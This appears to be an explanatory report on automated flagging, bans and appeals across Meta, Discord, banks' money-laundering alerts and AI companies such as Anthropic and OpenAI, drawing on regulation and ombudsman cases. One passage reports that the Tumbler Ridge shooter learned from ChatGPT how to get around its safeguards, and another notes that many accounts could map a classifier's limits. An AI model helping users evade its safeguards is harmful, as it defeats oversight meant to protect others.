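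The number of people who stay wrongly banned also depends on appeals. Suppose 40 per cent of wrongly banned users appeal. If human staff made 100,000 mistakes and half of the appeals succeeded, 80,000 people would stay banned. If the AI made 87,000 mistakes but only one appeal in ten succeeded, about 83,500 people would stay banned.

Roberts also said that Meta's older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Those cases are therefore not evidence against the new tools. But his comparison with human staff is also less relevant to people like the Hansons. They needed the new tools to be better than the old ones, and he gave no figure for that. Better detection would not fix the problems with their appeal either.

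### How Discord banned people its staff had cleared

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts in 2026 even though people reviewed its flags, apparently correctly.

Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Because similar-looking images can cause false positives, staff are supposed to check each match before Discord acts, and until then the system should only pause the user's uploads. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug turned the pause into a ban. The same bug kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the account.

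The fault began in May and affected about 8,200 accounts before the first weekend of July, when Discord banned about 200 more. The users banned that weekend had posted images with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user said Discord had accused him of posting child abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot. Users compared their cases in public, and Discord admitted the fault on 7 July.

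The weekend's rate of about 100 bans a day wasn't unusually high. Even if the bug appeared on 1 May, it had caused an average of almost 130 a day. People probably noticed the bug that weekend because the images looked alike. Someone banned over a holiday photo in May had no reason to connect the ban with a stranger's ban over a spreadsheet.

Discord has not said how many people appealed, but individual appeals evidently did not expose the fault for two months. An employee who opened one would probably have found a harmless image and a colleague's correct decision to clear it, so a single account still banned would have looked like a clerical error. The total was also tiny, about 0.004 per cent of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, so it would hardly have changed the overall ban rate.

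Discord could have found the problem on the first day by comparing the accounts its staff had cleared with those still banned. Tests of the reviewers' judgement would have missed it, because their judgement was fine. Discord says it has restored everyone, though Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) notes that users of X added a correction disputing this.

### What European law requires of an appeal

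The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects the Hansons because they live in Portugal. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also protects companies.

Article 17 requires a platform that restricts an account or a post to give a clear and specific reason and to say how the user can challenge the decision. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it complies, but she reports that it often notifies users only that they have broken "a" rule. Meta could have told Hanson which of her posts was the problem while revealing very little about its detection methods, which it has some reason to keep secret.

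Article 20 requires most platforms to run a free complaints system. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Software may still ban an account by itself, but a platform would break this rule if a machine refused the user's appeal within minutes with no one involved. The article doesn't say how much the supervising staff must do, so it leaves open what counts as real involvement.

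Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025, Notebookcheck reports. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why.

When Meta rejected Hanson's appeal, it told her she could not request another review. That may have been true within Meta, but Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, free or for a small fee. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

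### Dispute bodies without the evidence

Platforms reverse many of their decisions when users complain. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission counted 165 million contested decisions in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms overturned about 30 per cent of them. In their own reports for the second half of 2025, the largest platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints, of which 17.7 million (39 per cent) led to a reversal.

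The independent bodies find against platforms more often. User Rights, in Berlin, did so in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system is needed. They acknowledge that the figure includes default decisions. In disputes where the platform was supposed to supply the content it had restricted, User Rights had to decide 66 per cent without enough information, and nearly all of those went to the user by default.

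| Who reviewed the decision | Share decided against the platform |
| --- | --- |
| Platforms, on internal complaints | about 30% |
| Dispute bodies, in the Commission's count | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could see the content | 59% |
| User Rights, after a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded proceedings | 84.4% |

As with health insurers, these rates cover only contested decisions, so they are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They are also little guide to account bans. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which he runs, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts. In these cases the Centre asks for the last item the platform moderated on the account, and usually receives nothing. By the end of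 March it had been able to decide fewer than 150 of them, or under 3 per cent, on the case material.

A Hungarian dispute body has rejected cases from owners of hacked accounts because it could not identify a separate decision by the platform that they could challenge.

A ruling in the user's favour is often not enough either. User Rights checks whether platforms end up following its recommendations, including those that agree with the platform's original decision. TikTok did so in nearly 90 per cent of cases and Meta in around 13 per cent. Users who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69 per cent of the time, compared with less than 7 per cent for Meta's platforms. On those figures, the Hansons would have been unlikely to get their accounts back this way, although they could have taken a favourable ruling to court.

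## Bank accounts closed on suspicions the customer may not be told

A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering is less free to explain itself than Meta was with the Hansons, because telling the customer that it has reported the suspicion can be a crime. In 2024/25, UK banks and building societies ended 473,556 customer relationships because of financial crime, according to data that the FCA, the financial regulator, released under freedom of information law. That was 85 per cent more than five years earlier, and nobody knows how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

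### From alert to closed account

The law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering. Large banks do this mainly with transaction monitoring, software that checks payments against rules or scores them. A rule might detect twelve transfers to a new recipient in one night, or "structuring", which means splitting cash into deposits too small for the bank to have to report. When a payment matches a rule or its score reaches a threshold, the system raises an alert, the industry's word for a flag.

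An analyst then does a quick first check (triage) and closes the alert if there is an obvious explanation, such as a house sale. Otherwise the alert goes to an investigator, who reads the account history, looks into the other parties and may contact the customer. If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). US banks file it with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In the UK, staff report to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency (NCA). Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which American banks estimated that a SAR takes an average of 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's estimate. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want to file fewer SARs.

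The bank decides separately whether to block a payment, restrict the account, close it or carry on as before. A SAR does not oblige it to close the account, but several SARs about one customer often count against them. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* suggests that an expectation that banks will drop such customers may have caused some of them to lose access to banking. For example, a restaurant that deposits its cash every night could set off the same rule every month. After five reports its file would look damning, although it would contain only the bank's own repeated suspicion.

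### What banks call a false alert

The best-sourced figures on alerts date from 2017. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or four for every 100 alerts. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a page by a software vendor, cites a 2025 study by the consultancy Everest Group that found a similar 2 to 4 per cent. On these figures, about 96 per cent of alerts lead to no SAR. The true share is probably a little lower, because one SAR can combine several alerts.

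But the industry usually calls an alert "false" when the analyst clears it without filing a report, which is the definition in *Transaction Monitoring Tuning* from MemberCheck, another vendor. An alert therefore counts as false even if the analyst has cleared a skilful launderer, and as correct even if the bank has reported an innocent customer. The industry's figure measures how often analysts agree with the software, and is a poor measure of how many flagged customers were innocent.

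Banks can seldom do better, because they rarely learn how a case ended. A bank that files a SAR typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association. In the 2017 survey, banks that kept track said law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of their SARs. Applied to the totals, that would be about one alert in 600. But investigators can use a SAR without contacting the bank, so silence doesn't show that the customer was innocent. Launderers are rare, so the base-rate problem that made most of the payment company's fraud flags wrong must affect these alerts too, but nobody can reliably measure by how much.

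The UK data show what happens later in the process.

| UK banks and building societies | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal reports to the nominated officer | 924,014 | 1,684,712 | +82% |
| Reports passed to the NCA | 469,190 | 620,872 | +32% |
| Customers dropped over financial crime | 256,176 | 473,556 | +85% |
| Applicants refused over financial crime | 385,602 | 1,076,895 | +179% |
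| Staff in financial crime roles | 11,256 | 20,009 | +78% |

Nominated officers passed on 51 per cent of internal reports in 2019/20 and 37 per cent in 2024/25, so they judged that a growing share of their colleagues' suspicions did not need to go to the NCA. Yet the number of dropped customers grew about as fast as the number of internal reports. Banks may now be closing accounts on suspicions they consider too weak to report, but the totals can't confirm this because they don't link reports to customers. A bank may also report one person several times, or drop someone for benefit fraud, which the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) says belongs in the count of dropped customers.

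### What the bank may not say

In the UK, the offence is called tipping off. Under section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, people working in banking and other regulated businesses may not reveal that someone has made a suspicion report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* adds that they may not reveal an actual or planned money-laundering investigation. The ban covers telling anyone, including the customer's spouse or business partner, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

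The American rule is stricter in that a bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report, or anything that would reveal that one exists, even if the disclosure would not harm an investigation.

There is good reason to keep these reports secret, since a launderer who learns of one can empty the account, destroy records or threaten the employee who wrote it. Secrecy also protects innocent customers to some extent, because a leaked report could ruin them.

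The secrecy is hardest on a customer whose money is frozen. A British bank that suspects it is holding criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before moving it, and banks made 32,821 such requests in 2024/25. While the bank waits, the customer may know only that a payment has not gone through. If the authorities ask a court to extend the freeze, an exception reproduced by Better Regulation lets the bank tell the customer about the application. By then the customer may have missed a rent payment or a house purchase.

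### Questions a bank can still ask

Secrecy rules protect the suspicious activity report (SAR) but leave a bank considerable room to discuss the payment with the customer. In the US, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), issued with the banking regulators on 2 September, responds to banks that had asked how they could keep SARs secret and still communicate openly with customers. It says that confidentiality does not stop a bank from discussing "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents", as quoted by Banking Dive.

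According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026), a bank can generally tell a customer that it suspects a particular transaction is fraudulent, and ask what it was for and where the money came from. It can also say that it is closing the account because of suspicious activity. The clarification does not require banks to tell customers any of this, and the Federal Reserve stresses that it changes no legal requirement. American banks could presumably have said all this before, and those that told customers nothing were often more secretive than the law demanded. In January, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quoted an exchange in which a bank answered "We can't tell you that" when asked why it had suspended an account.

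British banks have to be more careful, because even a true remark about a payment could prejudice an investigation, but they can still ask ordinary questions. Menz, writing after the NCA published guidance on better reports in 2023, discusses why financial firms should question customers before filing a report, and how to do so without tipping them off. Asking early is safer for the bank because there is no report yet to reveal. It is also more useful to the customer, whose answer can prevent a report.

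The wording of the bank's question also matters. If the bank asks what Friday's payments were for, the customer who made twelve transfers in one night can send the wedding caterer's invoice. If it asks her to "explain recent activity", she may send a payslip instead. A launderer might send a forged invoice, but the investigator could then check it by phoning the caterer.

Employees could be prosecuted for saying too much, so many will say too little, which usually only annoys the customer. A bank could counter this by giving staff approved questions for each common type of alert and recording whether anyone asked them before it closed the account.

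### AI agents that clear or escalate alerts

An AI agent can take over much of the triage. It collects the account history, searches for the names involved, writes up its reasoning, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. Wrongly closing an alert lets a criminal carry on, while wrongly escalating one brings the customer closer to losing the account and means the investigator starts from a written case against the customer.

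Companies that sell monitoring software make large claims for AI. Sanction Scanner says that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false and that AI can cut these by 70 to 80 per cent. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 950 are false in the industry's sense. If AI removed 75 per cent of those and kept every good one, about 240 false alerts and 50 good ones would remain, so the share of good alerts would rise from 5 to 17 per cent. That would save a great deal of work, but software can reach such a figure by learning to clear the kinds of alerts analysts used to clear, including those they cleared by mistake.

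A bank can test the alerts an agent closes by having people reinvestigate a random sample without seeing the agent's reasoning. If the agent closes 9,000 alerts and staff find nothing wrong in a sample of 300, it could still have wrongly closed as many as 1 per cent of them, or 90 cases. Testing the alerts it escalates is harder, because the file may not contain the innocent explanation. The bank would have to contact some of those customers and see how often their answers changed the result.

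Agents may also make weak suspicions look stronger. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* criticizes the practice of judging a SAR when the bank files it, by such things as clear writing and whether it covers who, what, why and where. Language models can write a report that meets these standards even when the suspicion is groundless. An expert quoted in Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* expects agents to produce more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones.

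FinCEN, an American regulator, proposed a rule in April 2026 that would count effective use of AI in a bank's favour, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. FinCEN says in its *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) that it shares the industry's concerns about applying "model risk management", which means testing and documenting a model before and after a bank relies on it, to anti-money-laundering work. Banks are right that this can be slow and expensive, but rewarding them for using AI while relaxing the tests would leave customers with little protection, especially as customers can't see the errors themselves.

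In the UK, the nominated officer must be an individual and must consider each internal report before deciding whether it goes to the NCA. This puts a human in the loop for reports, but not for the alerts that an agent clears, and not necessarily for the decision to close an account.

### Ninety days' notice, with exceptions

Since 28 April 2026, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* have required British banks to give customers at least 90 days' notice of a closure, up from two months, and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The notice must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Previously the payment rules did not require banks to give a reason. The new rules cover only contracts made on or after that date, so most existing customers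 don't benefit yet.

They also don't help most people suspected of a financial crime. A bank doesn't have to give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, including fraud and money laundering. The Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable *belief*, but its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) says it accepted the industry's view that this would be too hard to meet, given the lower standards in other financial crime law.

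The exception depends on how someone used the account, so it can apply to an innocent holder. If fraudsters trick a teenager into letting them receive money through his account, the bank can close the account without notice even if it believes him. Another exception applies when the bank cannot complete its identity and background checks, so a customer who misses a request for documents while abroad could also lose the account without notice.

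None of this forbids the bank from giving notice or reasons. Where tipping-off law allows, it could still send a short explanation and the ombudsman's address. A customer who receives neither may not realise there is anyone to complain to.

### Human intervention under EU law from 2027

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks make decisions through automated processes or AI on three conditions. They may use only data gathered through their checks on customers. Decisions on whether to accept or keep a customer, whether to carry out a one-off transaction, and how closely to check someone must be "subject to meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, "except in relation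 to a report" of suspicion.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows separate legal permissions of this kind. Unlike Article 22, this permission requires human intervention even if the customer never asks for it.

The paragraph does not define meaningful intervention or say whether a person must act before the closure takes effect, although a check meant to ensure accuracy would be of little use to the customer months later. It also leaves unclear how much a bank must explain when it closes an account because of something it has reported. The exception covers the report, so the customer should still be able to challenge the closure. But if any honest explanation would reveal the report, the bank will probably give a vague one, leaving the human reviewer as the main safeguard.

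### Evidence that only the ombudsman sees

A British customer whose bank won't explain why it closed an account can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to put things right. A rule quoted in the service's decision *DRN-5739583* lets it accept evidence in confidence and show the customer only an edited version, a summary or a description. In *DRN-5429960*, a complaint against NatWest, the ombudsman judged some material sensitive and clearly relevant, and so decided to rely on it without letting the customer see it.

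This gives the customer an independent reviewer who can see the bank's reasons, which Meta's users mostly lack. The ombudsman can check whether the evidence supports the bank's suspicion, but if she may not describe a payment to the customer, she may never learn that it was for a wedding. Customers have to guess what the bank suspects and argue against that. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6235906*, a man whose accounts HSBC had closed suspected that the bank had made assumptions about him because of his employer's supposed links, and pointed out that he was not under sanctions himself. In the Service's *DRN-5907808*, another customer wanted to know why NatWest had dropped him after many years. The ombudsman's investigator looked at the confidential evidence and found that the bank had not treated him unfairly, but he still did not learn the reason.

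Few closures can reach the ombudsman. Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) lists 36,200 complaints about current accounts in 2024/25. Even if all of them had been about closures, they would equal less than 8 per cent of the number of customers banks dropped over financial crime that year. An analysis by the consumer group Which?, reported in *Banks accused of closing accounts of innocent customers*, found that the ombudsman sided with the customer in over three in ten closure complaints in 2022/23. As with health insurance appeals, that rate doesn't show how many of the closures that never reached the ombudsman were wrong. To judge those, the FCA would need to audit a random sample of closures, with access to the confidential files.

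### A student, £600 and a fraud marker

The ombudsman can hear both sides more fully when the dispute is about a fraud marker. This is an entry in Cifas, a database that British banks share, and it can make it hard to open an account anywhere. Before a bank adds a marker, it must have "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence of an identified fraud and give the customer a chance to explain. That is a higher standard than for a suspicion report or a closure without notice.

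The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5639795* concerns Mr M, a student who banked with HSBC. In March 2024 another bank told HSBC that one of its customers had sent Mr M £600 for goods and was now reporting a fraud. The flag therefore came from a person's complaint rather than monitoring software. Mr M's statements looked suspicious because, soon after the money arrived, he had made two cash withdrawals and moved some of it to another account in his name.

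HSBC restricted Mr M's account, asked him where the money had come from, and reviewed his transactions. In the review it recorded "no financial crime concerns", but it later decided that money was moving through the account too quickly and that he was a money mule, someone who passes on the proceeds of crime. In August it told him it was closing the account, and it lodged a marker. Mr M asked HSBC to remove the marker in 2025 because he was worried that he would lose an internship over it. HSBC refused, and the ombudsman's investigator agreed with the bank.

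Mr M then produced his chats with the person who had reported him, a former friend. They appeared to show that the friend had reported him despite knowing he had already refunded the £600. The ombudsman, Sandra Quinn, sent this evidence to HSBC and got no reply. She ordered the bank to remove the marker, and to pay £100 because its five-month review had taken too long.

Quinn accepted that HSBC had enough evidence when it lodged the marker, but she was surprised that it had not questioned why the fraud report came nearly six months after the payment. HSBC had also asked where the money came from, when the important question was whether Mr M had given it back. Mr M told the ombudsman service that he did not fully remember the transaction, because he used to resell things to people at school. A customer who is told the date, the sender and the accusation knows which messages to look for.

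Asking the customer does not always produce a reliable answer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5890520*, a 17-year-old had let a stranger use his Monzo account, supposedly to invest in cryptocurrency, and buyers of non-existent football tickets had paid money into it. He told Monzo this, then gave the ombudsman service a different story, apparently because he feared his mother would find out. Quinn believed what he had told Monzo and ordered the bank to remove the marker, because suspecting that he might have known about the fraud was not enough to justify it.

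In both cases the bank questioned the customer about suspected fraud before it lodged the marker, as the Cifas standard requires. Banks could also question customers before many of the closures that the law allows without notice, at least where they can hold the disputed money while they wait for an answer.

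## How AI companies review the users their systems flag

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to tell a user they have banned, whereas a bank that won't explain a decision to a customer can often cite a law that restricts what it may say. AI companies also tend to know users mainly from what they have typed, and a novelist writing about a murder may type much the same things as someone planning one.

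### From classifier to ban

Anthropic monitors conversations with Claude using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that these classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or trained to detect a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once while the user chats. Other software compares uploaded images with known child abuse material.

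Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban a flagged user. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form, and individual subscribers can still export their data. The overview of the EU report describes the classifiers but gives no figure for how many bans a person reviews before they take effect.

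OpenAI promises more human involvement, at least in cases of possible violence. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software flags an account or conversation and trained staff assess it in context. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may close the user's other accounts. The most worrying cases go to a more thorough investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

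The wording is weaker for other violations. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), staff "may" review flagged content, and the company "may" give the user its reasons and "may" reassess the decision on appeal. Someone flagged for spam therefore has less assurance of human review than someone flagged for threats.

Some bans also combine human and automated decisions. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described software that counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. Staff had typically confirmed the individual violations, and a person read the appeals. According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, the warnings give users a chance to adjust before they lose access.

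### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes its worldwide totals every six months. The latest are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. Previous editions give the ban figures for late 2025 (Anthropic) and the totals for the two periods before that (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic). No AI Lockout's campaign page, *Public Data. Public Sources*, preserves the appeal figures for late 2025.

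| Company and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
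| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | No worldwide figure | No worldwide figure | No worldwide figure | – | – |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but reversals grew almost 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, about 13,000 would have led to reversals instead of 42,000. Anthropic may have started banning more people by mistake, or it may have become better at admitting mistakes. A single faulty rule that it later corrected could also explain much of the increase in reversals.

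The totals can't settle this because they don't include the reasons for the bans. A spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts can add a thousand bans to the total and has little reason to appeal. Other bans have nothing to do with misuse. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who say they lost access after proving their identity with Russian documents. If the complaints are accurate, a reviewer needed to check where these people lived, and reading their chats would have been a poor way to find out.

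Anthropic also leaves out how often its classifiers are wrong. As with health insurers, the overturn rate doesn't show this, because about 11 million of the bans were not appealed. If 1 per cent of those bans were mistakes, 110,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned, more than twice as many as were restored on appeal.

Having people review every ban and appeal would be expensive but not unreasonable. At two minutes each, reviewing 11.4 million bans would take 380,000 hours, or about 380 full-time reviewers for six months. Reviewing the appeals at 15 minutes each would take about 100 reviewers.

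OpenAI omits more. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 794 government requests for user data, but no worldwide number of bans, appeals or reversals. The page links to separate EU figures, but these are hard to use as ban counts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that warnings are counted as suspensions and that several actions against one piece of content may be counted separately.

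European regulators may be able to find out more. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that ChatGPT has passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI must therefore assess the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to fundamental rights, and the European Commission can investigate the systems behind it.

### A company locked out for 15 hours

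In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and more than 60 of its staff's accounts. According to the notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations, and Anthropic's team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings". The notice did not specify a policy. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

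Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained on X, and Anthropic restored the company's access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina then wrote that the ban had apparently been a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, treats the restoration as confirmation of this. That goes a little too far, because a company might also restore a customer's access to end bad publicity. Still, Anthropic can't have had very strong evidence for a ban it was willing to undo within a day.

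If the notice was accurate, a person had already reviewed the signals and approved the ban. That person may have confirmed that the classifiers had fired many times, but that would not show whether the flags were correct. Staff at a fintech firm like Belo presumably discuss fraud and stolen cards regularly in order to prevent them. Anthropic could have found out what the conversations were for by calling the company.

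How many accounts to close also needed a separate decision. Even if one employee had misused Claude, that would have justified closing only that employee's account, and it's hard to see why the other staff should have lost theirs before anyone spoke to their employer.

On 5 June 2026 a technical fault at OpenAI suspended some users' accounts. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that the suspensions were incorrect, and Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) shows that it fixed the problem in under three hours. A user called rvarella wrote afterwards in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that people's appeals were still failing without explanation. The reply confirmed the fault and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. It is unknown whether the fault caused those users' bans, but an appeal reviewer could find out by comparing the time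 of each ban with the time of the incident.

### Tumbler Ridge

Canadian police say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

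The fullest official description is a letter from OpenAI's head of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned her. But they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral.

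The software therefore worked as intended, and any error was in the human decision or the criteria. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chats described several scenarios involving gun violence, that some staff thought they showed an intention to commit real violence, and that several urged senior leaders to alert the police. OpenAI has said it considered doing so. If the Journal is right, staff with the relevant information recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

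The ban also had a drawback, since OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on that account. She opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders within weeks, and the company set out its changes in its letter of 26 February. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to periodically review its automated systems' thresholds and, at the ministers' request, to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities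 of credible threats* describes the change as a promise to notify police of threats sooner.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She dated the work with experts to "several months" earlier, seemingly before the shooting, but did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force by the winter, OpenAI might have found this case again by rereading the accounts it had banned for violence under the old criteria. Any company that loosens its criteria for referral should probably reread its earlier bans, since it already has a list of the people most likely to be affected.

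British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without the full chats, which the lawsuit may eventually produce, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision that turned out badly or missed something obvious.

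### What a lower threshold costs

OpenAI's reviewers had to decide in June 2025 without knowing about the later shooting, which is what makes calling the police seem the obvious choice now. They would also have had to apply the same criteria to everyone else who wrote similar things.

In the invented example below, 10,000 accounts reach the closer investigation in three months, and ten of their owners later attack someone.

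| Criteria for referral | People referred | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Attackers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 196 | 6 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 | 2 |
| Refer everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |

Loosening the strict criteria identifies four more attackers but also sends the police to 1,796 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 449 for each attacker. Referring everyone finds the last two attackers and adds almost 4,000 harmless people for each. At four hours per referral, police work would rise from 800 hours under the strict criteria to 8,000 under the looser ones and 40,000 if everyone were referred, and urgent cases would have to wait among the others.

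Some of the others will have made real threats that deserved attention, and a few may be glad that someone came. Many people would accept 449 short visits from a calm officer for a chance to prevent another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, but the visits are harder to justify if a referral can lead to prison.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether, for example,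 he was answering prompts in a story. He may still have been dangerous, and with a child's life at stake, a referral seems right on the reported facts, but OpenAI should have sent the whole conversation.

OpenAI cited press coverage of this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to an arrest or a charge. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these numbers. It would help to know how many referrals the police closed after a single conversation.

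AI companies can also take steps short of calling the police. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user keeps returning to the idea of hurting someone. Ending a chat by mistake does the user very little harm, so the threshold for doing it can be low.

### Why companies withhold reasons

Explaining exactly what triggered a ban carries a serious risk, because it also tells the user what to change next time. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned after her ban, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports a journalist's finding that she had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. Someone with many accounts could collect explanations and work out the classifier's limits.

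But secrecy also hides mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic was using a hidden safeguard to restrict the use of its model Claude Fable 5 for developing advanced language models. After criticism it made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A researcher who is restricted by mistake can report it if the restriction is visible, but if it is hidden she may conclude that the model is bad at her task.

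Giving partial reasons would address much of the concern. A company could tell the user which rule it believes she broke, the date and conversation involved, and what kind of evidence would help, while withholding the classifier's score, its threshold and the phrases that trigger it. A novelist flagged for a conversation about poison on 14 March could then send the chapter it belongs to, while a poisoner would learn little from the same notice because he already knows what he asked about. Even the name of the employee whose account had raised the signals would have helped Belo.

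Even a date and a rule are useful to someone who is testing the system with hundreds of accounts, so a company might reasonably tell an established business customer more than someone who opened an account that morning. Where there is a real risk of violence, warning the user before the police arrive could be dangerous.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give clear reasons when they restrict an account, but Anthropic says the act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. A user banned over an ordinary private chat may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than the Hansons had from Meta.

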